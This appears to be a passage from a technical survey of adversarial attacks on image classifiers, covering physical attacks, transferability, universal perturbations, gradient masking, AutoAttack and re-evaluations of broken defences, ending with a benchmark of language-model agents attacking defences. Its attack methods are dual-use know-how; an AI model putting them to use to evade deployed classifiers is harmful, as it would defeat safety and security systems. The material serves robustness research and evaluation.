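They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball. The printer reproduced colours poorly, so they added random colour errors to the transformations, along with variations in lighting. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

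| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network misclassified the turtle in 98 of 100 photographs, although it had labelled an unaltered print correctly every time. Many of the other errors were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. These results show that ordinary changes of angle and light are not enough to protect the network. However, the photographs were not a random sample of viewpoints, and two objects are too few to give a failure rate for objects in general.

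The solid objects fall outside the threat models behind most robustness figures, because Athalye and colleagues penalised visible change without setting a fixed limit ε. Some of their examples are noticeably altered. A certificate at ε = 4/255 for every photograph of an ordinary turtle would therefore not necessarily cover photographs of the altered one. The texture generally had to change more for the attack to work from a wider range of viewpoints.

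### The dispute over realistic attackers

Under the standard rules, the attacker is given a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed picture to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who helped to devise FGSM. They noted that someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and a thief can show a stolen phone any face or mask.

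Gilmer and colleagues' best-known case is the stop sign, since researchers often motivate defences with an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A car must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues add that ε is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

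*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws on evidence from practice to argue that attackers use simple tactics. When presenting the work in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's deep-learning detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the ones they inspected more closely used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

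If attacks are rare, a robust model may cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model with accuracy A and a robust one that is less accurate by z. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. Before training costs, their cost equation balances at

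$$z=\frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}.$$

With A = 95%, p = 1% and equal costs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the permitted loss is about 48 points. The conclusion depends heavily on r, which Raff and colleagues accept can be very large in cases such as loan fraud. They also assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs no more often under attack than on ordinary inputs. Both assumptions favour the robust model.

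The incident record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a database contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a mistake caused by an invisible change would resemble any other mistake. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers do adapt to machine-learning detectors. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes phishing sites that avoid copying a legitimate page exactly, because a detector could match an exact copy to the original. These attackers rely on expertise in phishing rather than on computer-vision methods.

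The objection also weakens the attack results less than the defences. An attacker who may submit any image can submit one with a tiny change, so a network that fails when each pixel changes by at most one level is still vulnerable to that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues refute the inference that a network robust at a small ε is secure in use. They criticise defences justified on security grounds, not research with other aims, such as understanding how models generalise.

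Someone who can only put stickers on a sign cannot adjust every pixel of the camera's image. Only physical tests can measure that threat, and recent ones have gone beyond printed pages. *CAPAA* (2025) projected patterned light onto a real slow cooker and made three image classifiers mislabel it, with a method designed to tolerate changes in camera position. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) attacked traffic-sign classifiers with printed patches along the edges of signs, photographed from several distances and angles. It reports that the attack was somewhat robust to changes in both, though the signs were on A4 paper and much smaller than real ones.

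*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 72.76% against convolutional networks and 70.63% against vision transformers for a 1:18 model car wrapped in camouflage film. The rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that evaluation of physical attacks has not kept up with their design, and calls for more systematic tests based on whole scenes. The objects, distances and lighting differ too much between these experiments to compare the networks' robustness by success rate.

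## VGG: attacks that carry over from one architecture to another

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and found that an example made for one network often fools another. This property, known as transferability, makes a black-box attack through a substitute network possible.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured this transfer on MNIST digits, using small networks without convolutional layers. For each network, the researchers distorted the training images until it misclassified all of them, then gave the distorted images to the other networks. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images made for a network with two layers of 200 units. The smaller network made no errors on the original images, or on images with random noise about one and a half times as large as the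 adversarial distortion.

Across all pairs, the error ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest error came from a pair of linear classifiers, using examples with an average distortion of 0.1. Examples made for the second classifier itself fooled it completely at an average distortion of only 0.062. Some of the variation therefore reflects the size of the distortion rather than similarity between the networks. Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate halves of the training set, and many examples still transferred, so adversarial examples are not just a product of one particular training sample.

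### One pattern for many pictures

An attacker may not even need a separate change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that alters the label of most images:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi,\qquad \Pr_{x}\big[\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here k̂(x) is the label that the network returns for image x, ξ limits the size of the pattern, and 1 − δ is the share of labels that the pattern should change. The search starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images, skipping any whose label the current pattern already changes. For each of the others, it finds approximately the smallest extra change that pushes the image over a decision boundary, adds this to the pattern and projects the result back inside the limit, as PGD does. It makes several passes through the images until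 the pattern changes enough labels.

They computed one pattern for each network from 10,000 training images, ten for each class, with an ℓ∞ limit of ten 8-bit levels. They then added each pattern to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changed.

| Pattern made for | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
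| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16 | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

The fooling rate counts every image whose label changes, including images the network had already misclassified, so it isn't an error rate. But whenever a label changes, the network was wrong either before or after the change, so true robust accuracy at 10/255 is at most 21.7% for VGG-16 and 16.0% for ResNet-152. These bounds come from an attack that wasn't tailored to individual images. Attacks that are tailored to each image give much tighter bounds (the undefended ResNet-50 scored zero at 4/255).

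The VGG patterns transferred best. The VGG-16 pattern changed ResNet-152's labels for 63.4% of images, while the ResNet-152 pattern changed VGG-16's labels for only 47.0%. Each network has more than one such pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five for GoogLeNet, almost perpendicular to one another, by reordering the training images. The patterns mostly changed the labels to a few dominant ones, which may occupy large regions of the image space.

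The attacker needs little data. A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each class, changed over 30% of the labels GoogLeNet assigned. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reached a 56% fooling rate with only 16 images. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) used no training images and searched for a pattern that strongly activates the network's internal layers. Its patterns changed 47.1% of VGG-16's labels and 56.4% of GoogLeNet's. When each network's pattern was applied to the other network, the rates were about 34% and 41%.

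### Attacks prepared on several networks

Changes tailored to each picture transfer more often, at least when they are large. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) chose 100 ImageNet pictures that three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classified correctly. Examples optimised on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time and GoogLeNet 95%. Examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 79% of the time, and those from GoogLeNet fooled it 81%. With 100 pictures, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so small differences between these rates may be due to chance.

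These changes averaged about 23 levels in root mean square, a measure of the typical change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4 levels. When Liu and colleagues kept the average below 2, the examples still fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well. An attack made without access to a network's weights may therefore fail at a perturbation size that would succeed with access, so its failure would not mean the network is robust.

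Targeted attacks hardly transferred at all. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, a second network returned it for at most 4% of the examples. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked several networks at once, by minimising

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,J_i(x')_t\Big)+\lambda\,d(x,x').$$

J_i(x')_t is the probability that network i gives to the target label t for the altered image x'. The weights α_i add up to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises distance from the original image, but the experiments set λ to zero. The idea is that a change that fools several networks is more likely to exploit something they share. The experiments held out each of the five networks in turn and attacked it with images prepared on the other four.

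| Unseen network | Returned the target label | Still correct after an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 5% |

For each unseen ResNet, the attacked networks included two other ResNets, which probably explains its higher targeted rate. The targeted changes were larger than before, at about 30 levels, but the untargeted ones were smaller, at about 17.

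Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of the different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, which counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier explanation that attacks transfer because perturbations align with the weights of different models. For one picture, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels each network gave in a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries of the correctly labelled region lay close together for all five networks, so a large enough step left the region in every one. VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong labels inside that region. A small change that lands in the hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why small changes transfer badly. This evidence comes from only one picture and one plane.

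Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial classifier whose architecture, training data and list of labels they did not know. They judged that it had labelled all 100 original images correctly. It gave labels unrelated to the picture for 76% of the targeted examples prepared on four networks and 57% of those prepared on VGG-16 alone. Its label was close to the chosen target for 18% and 2% respectively. Most of the untargeted examples transferred too. They did not query the service to build a substitute, so keeping Clarifai's model secret was little protection against changes this large.

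Later papers report higher success rates, but the averages can overstate how well an attack transfers. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average above 98.6% for its ensemble method over seven networks, including the four used to prepare the examples. Another attack in the same comparison averages 94.8% over all seven networks but 89.3% over the three that the attacker had not used.

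Transferred examples can also fool networks with defences. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), examples made on four ordinary networks fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, although the attack used no information about how the defences worked.

### Eighteen networks compared

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, including AlexNet (the 2012 network that started the field's rapid growth), VGG, Inception and ResNet. They drew 1,000 validation images and left out those that a given network already misclassified. For each network they used binary search to find small successful changes, with an iterative version of FGSM for ℓ∞ and Carlini and Wagner's attack for ℓ2. On random target labels, the average ℓ∞ change for the networks with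 the best combinations of accuracy and robustness followed

$$d_\infty=\big[2.9\,\ln(1-a)+6.2\big]\times10^{-2},$$

where a is the network's clean accuracy. VGG-16, with an accuracy of 71.5%, gets about 0.026 from the formula, or 6.5 levels. NASNet, a network designed by automated search with an accuracy of 82.7%, gets 0.011, or 2.8 levels. Halving the error rate reduces the distance by about 0.02. Su and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of accuracy alone may cost robustness.

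The fit does not support so strong a conclusion. The formula uses only six networks on the Pareto frontier, which no other network in the study beats on both accuracy and robustness. Robustness must fall as accuracy rises along such a frontier, because otherwise the less accurate network would not be on it. The choice of networks therefore guarantees that the curve slopes downward, and the data determine only its shape. Away from the frontier, MobileNet-0.50-160 has low accuracy (59.1%) and is among the most vulnerable networks. Within the ResNet family, the deeper networks were more accurate and also needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool.

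The results better support the finding that architecture affects robustness more than size does. Networks from the same family had similar robustness despite differences in depth and number of parameters. But the families also differed in age and training, and the study did not retrain them all in the same way.

Su and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another, across all 306 ordered pairs of networks. Examples from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred much better than those from any other network, under every attack method. This transfer was mainly one-way. VGG-16's examples often fooled Inception-v2, for instance, but Inception-v2's did not transfer well to VGG. Su and colleagues suggest that VGG's plain stack of convolutions contains what the other designs have in common, though they did not test this. Examples from most other networks transferred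 mainly within their own family, so an attacker could use them to guess the architecture behind a black-box service.

FGSM examples transferred best. Carlini and Wagner's transferred worst, perhaps because their attack searches for the smallest change and stops just past the boundary of the network under attack, while another network's boundary may lie a little further away. Iterative FGSM examples also transferred better when made with fewer steps, much as single-step examples had survived printing and photography better. But the transfer tests with iterative FGSM used limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the pixel range, the smallest of which is more than six times 4/255. VGG's success as a source is therefore weak evidence about transfer at the limits used for robust accuracy.

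A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to a network's nearest adversarial example. A better attack might lower this bound by different amounts for different networks and so change their ranking. For a network as accurate as Inception v3, the formula predicts a distance of about 0.018, three times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed for random labels on that network. Inception v3 was not one of the six networks used to fit the formula, so it may be less robust than the formula predicts, but the iterative attack may also have overestimated the distances.

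Su and colleagues also computed CLEVER, a measure that does not depend on any attack, for 100 images. It uses extreme value statistics to estimate a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change. Because this estimate can exceed the true smallest change, CLEVER scores are not certificates. The study reports no certified accuracy for any of the 18 networks.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why separately trained networks fail on the same images. It argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Different networks learn many of the same patterns, so a change that fools one network often fools another.

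They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they compare

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The first average is positive if the feature helps predict the label. The second measures how well the feature predicts the label after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ. A useful but fragile feature has a clearly positive first average and a negative second one.

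Suppose a faint texture measures +0.2 in every dog picture and −0.2 in every cat picture, while ear shape measures +5 for dogs and −5 for cats, with a few exceptions. An attacker who can shift either measurement by 0.5 can flip the sign of the texture measurement but not the ear measurement. Ordinary training still rewards a classifier for using the texture, because texture predicts the label better than ear shape does.

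To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They then altered every training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 to make this network return a different class, and relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog but might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on the original test set with its true labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine, using an ℓ2 limit of 3.

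| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stricter test, because the visible content of every training picture is paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned from that content would also give test images labels shifted by one class, but this network did so for only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the alterations on an adversarially trained network, which such small changes rarely fool. A new network trained on the resulting pictures gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. The small alterations made on the ordinary network must therefore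 have carried information about the real classes.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features instead. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network's internal representations of the two nearly matched. Ordinary training on these new pictures gave 85.40% clean accuracy and 21.85% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, compared with 95.25% and 0.0% for ordinary training on the originals. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data. However, making the new pictures requires an adversarially trained network, so this method can't replace adversarial training.

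The evidence for the link to transfer is more direct but more limited. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from these images.

Preetum Nakkiran objected, in a published reply, that some adversarial examples are errors. He constructed examples that do not transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. Their experiments show that fragile features exist and that ordinary networks use them, but not what share of adversarial examples depends on these features. Their account fits transferable attacks best and explains less about examples like those in VGG-16's small hole.

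People may understand these features better than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people had to choose the label that a machine would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images tested. This doesn't undermine the relabelling result.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

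The features a network learns depend on its training as well as its architecture. A fair comparison of convolutional networks with vision transformers would therefore use the same data, training recipe and attacks, similar model sizes and several values of ε.

Hesse and colleagues' scores under FGSM and PGD depended heavily on training. On average, transformers scored 0.07 higher than convolutional networks with standard ImageNet data and only 0.02 higher with the larger ImageNet-21k, whereas the A1 training recipe raised the average score by 0.35. A transformer with a modern recipe could easily beat an older convolutional network for reasons unrelated to attention. The averages for the two architectures hold the dataset constant but not the recipe or model size, so they cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

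In the 2026 tests with a camouflaged model car, the attack's success rates against the two designs differed by only about two percentage points. The attack wasn't limited to small pixel changes, so this result doesn't show which design is more robust to changes of at most 4/255 per pixel.

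## Defences whose reported robustness did not survive better attacks

Undefended ResNet, Inception and VGG networks fail so badly under attack that even a careless test reveals it. Defended networks are harder to judge because an attack can fail either when there are no adversarial examples within the perturbation limit or when it doesn't find them, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases.

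Researchers have often mistaken an attack's failure to find adversarial examples for evidence that none exist. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which the adversarial examples remain but the gradients no longer point towards them. PGD and similar attacks then search in useless directions, and every image on which they fail counts as robust.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers had all claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on masked gradients, which came from three kinds of design.

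Some defences contain a step with no usable slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel hardly ever alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The paper's remedy is to run the picture through the rounding step g as normal, but to compute the gradient as if g had left the picture alone:

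$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

This approximation, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works because g(x) is close to x. It is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Other defences transform the picture at random before classifying it, so one gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. A third group runs a long loop of computation first, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up passing back through it. The attacker can search over other variables instead, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

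These methods reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two more to 5% and 9%. The seventh, tested on MNIST digits, kept 55% accuracy because imperfections in its components made the theoretically best attack fail in practice. Two of the broken defences were for ImageNet classifiers, and the paper tested them on Inception v3. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples.

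The paper also lists symptoms of gradient masking. A single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. Raising ε may barely increase the attack's success rate. The clearest symptom is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures, even though it could replace the picture entirely.

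### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, take skill and time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) assembled AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. Each of its four attacks covers a weakness in the others.

APGD is a version of PGD that guards against a badly chosen step size. It begins with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

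The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form this is

$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{r-c}{s_1-s_3},$$

where c is the correct class's score, r is the highest score of any other class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Take scores of 10, 8 and 4, with the correct class at 10. The loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the label nor the DLR loss. But it cuts the probability of the runner-up to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the usual training loss then has no gradient left. A defence can therefore defeat standard PGD just by producing very large scores. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss and tries nine wrong classes for each picture.

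The third attack, FAB, can succeed on some models with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per picture, so it doesn't depend on gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was over ten percentage points. Three of the CIFAR-10 defences they tested, by Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al., show how badly a single attack can fail. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

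| Attack | Pang | Chan | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, usual loss | 89.48% | 2.06% | 39.99% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 0.00% | 0.53% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 58.13% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 71.43% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 0.00% | 0.26% | 18.50% |
| Reported by the defence's designers | 31.4% | 15.5% | 52.4% |

Against Xiao's defence, FAB left the accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack was the most effective attack, which is a symptom of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues later gave it 30 random starts instead of one, the accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks have finished.

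### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence for ResNets that needed no adversarial examples in training. It has three parts.

The first part of the defence makes copies of a 32×32 CIFAR picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then adds random noise to each copy, shifts it slightly, and alters its contrast and colour. It scales the copies back up and stacks them, so the ResNet receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

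The second part adds a simple classifier to each of many layers inside the network. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of a ResNet-152, the classifiers on the middle layers mostly still predicted the original class, for example "dog" when the network's output had changed to "car". Combining the layers' predictions should therefore force an attacker to fool many layers at once.

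The third part, CrossMax, combines the layers' scores in a way that prevents one badly fooled layer from outweighing the rest, as it could in an ordinary average. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from that class's scores, and takes the median or the k-th highest value for each class.

Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog as follows, and the attacker has fooled only the last one.

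| Layer | Dog | Car | Dog, after CrossMax's subtractions | Car, after CrossMax's subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Last | 2 | 12 | −10 | 0 |

The plain averages are 3.7 for dog and 5.3 for car, so the attack succeeds. After CrossMax's subtractions, the medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the network correctly answers dog.

The same example shows how CrossMax can mislead an attacker. The dog's median of 0 comes from a layer that ranks "dog" first, and that layer's adjusted score stays at exactly 0 under any small change to the picture. The car's median comes from the middle layer alone. The gradient therefore depends on only one of the three layers, and which one can change from step to step. With a plain average, every layer would contribute to the gradient at every step.

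Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models. An ensemble of three defended networks kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the leaderboard's best was 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the ensemble kept about 48%, compared with the leaderboard's best of 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 test images, so its margin of error is about eight points.

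Fort and Lakshminarayanan also hypothesised that a model will be robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people. When they changed a picture without limit to raise their model's score for a class, the picture came to resemble that class. The same often happens with networks trained on adversarial examples, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence themselves with its official code because the larger models behind the 72% were not public. Before attacking it, they ran two checks for masking. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random choices.

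The other check tested the original attack rather than the defence. Researchers retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation code on this network. A sound attack should succeed every time, but this one succeeded in 60% of cases.

They then built an attack in stages. The table gives the accuracy left on 100 test images at 8/255.

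| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further steps and draws and a margin-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in measured robustness on CIFAR-10 came from preparing the attack on a copy of the defence without CrossMax. Images prepared this way fooled the complete defence more often than images prepared on the complete defence itself, so CrossMax had been making existing adversarial examples harder to find.

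Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had meanwhile evaluated the defence separately, and the paper includes their results. They adapted APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, in much the same way and reduced accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. Taking the better attack for each picture lowers these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. With only 100 pictures, the margin of error is about six or seven points, far smaller than the fall from 62%.

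This defence is empirical and has no certificates. Its guarantee gap on the CIFAR-10 images was 61.8 points after AutoAttack, so it could have been mistaken for a robust network that had not yet been verified. The adaptive attacks cut the gap to 10.9 points without proving any robustness, which means that roughly four fifths of the apparent robustness had never existed.

Evaluators can also make a defence look weaker than it is. A successful attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attacked pictures are within ε of the originals. An earlier version of the re-evaluation applied this limit at each stage of the attack to the change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could be ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved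 the attacked pictures to disk and checked them with a separate program.

The corrected result also undermines the argument that meaningful-looking changes to an image are evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the changes look meaningful, such as those that turn a cat into a dog, but the network has very little robustness. They note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also showed interpretable changes but had low robustness under adaptive attack.

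### A near-record score with almost no robustness

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built models whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated even more. They froze a trained classifier, put a small denoising network in front of it, and trained that network on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very low learning rate. The denoising network barely altered the images, so clean accuracy hardly changed.

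The front end masked gradients almost completely, even though it has no rounding step or other obvious obstacle to them. It also has a shortcut connection like ResNet's, which normally helps gradients to flow. Black-box attacks could still get through, so Boytsov and colleagues also added a randomized ensemble, a set of three models from which the system picks one at random each time it receives a picture.

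The table shows the effect of each ingredient on CIFAR-10, measured on 500 test images. The adaptive attack is a form of BPDA that computes gradients as if the front end were absent. Boytsov and colleagues did not run it where standard PGD had already succeeded.

| Model | Standard PGD | Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | Not run |
| One ResNet-18 with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
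| Random choice of three ResNet-18s | 2% | 76% | Not run |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the front end resists only the gradient attack and randomization resists only Square Attack. Randomization probably works against Square Attack, which is a random search, because a change in the output could come from either the search's last step or the use of a different network. Combining the two defences resists both attacks, but the combination still has almost no robustness.

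The best ensembles of this kind scored 74% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet under an extended AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% and 59.6% for the best models on RobustBench at the time. Because the samples were small, the ensembles' AutoAttack scores have margins of error of about five and nine points. Adaptive attacks cut the ensembles' accuracy to 5% and 0%. When Boytsov and colleagues started from classifiers already trained against attacks of 2/255, the ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial examples made for those classifiers without their front ends cut the complete system's accuracy to 18.2%.

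Randomness makes AutoAttack fail only when gradients are also masked. Croce and Hein had used it successfully on six randomized models, averaging each gradient over 20 draws for three of them. Boytsov and colleagues also found that it worked on ensembles of three different architectures without front ends. AutoAttack warns users when a model is random and suggests the version for randomized models, but Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. That version contains only gradient attacks, so users who switch to it lose Square Attack. In the journal version, Boytsov et al. (2025) describe their main goal as exposing AutoAttack's weaknesses rather than proposing a defence.

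### Which defences RobustBench accepts

Croce and colleagues limited RobustBench to models on which AutoAttack is usually reliable. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same picture, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with certificates. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

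A new entry also needs a public paper and normally a copy of the trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column.

The randomized ensembles built by Boytsov and colleagues have non-zero gradients and no optimisation loop, but they break the leaderboard's rule on repeatable output, so their 90.8% could never have appeared there. "Ensemble everything everywhere" breaks the same rule, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared it with leaderboard models. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. In their CIFAR-10 results for a single defended network, accuracy was 43.75% after the last attack but 53.12% in the final count, most likely because the network drew new noise when it reclassified the attacked pictures.

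A single model with a front end meets all three of RobustBench's technical rules. The ResNet-18 in the table would still get a low score, because Square Attack reduces its accuracy to about 1%. But the score would be about 17 points too high for the front-end model whose classifier had been trained against attacks of 8/255. The gradient attacks left that model with 82.6% accuracy, Square Attack reduced this to 60.8%, and examples made for the classifier alone reduced it to 43.6%. The drop under Square Attack would trigger the warning, however, and Croce and colleagues consider that a flagged entry may need an adaptive attack.

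### AI agents as attackers

Few published defences receive a careful adaptive attack from anyone other than their designers. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could carry out such attacks. They collected 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its altered images reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

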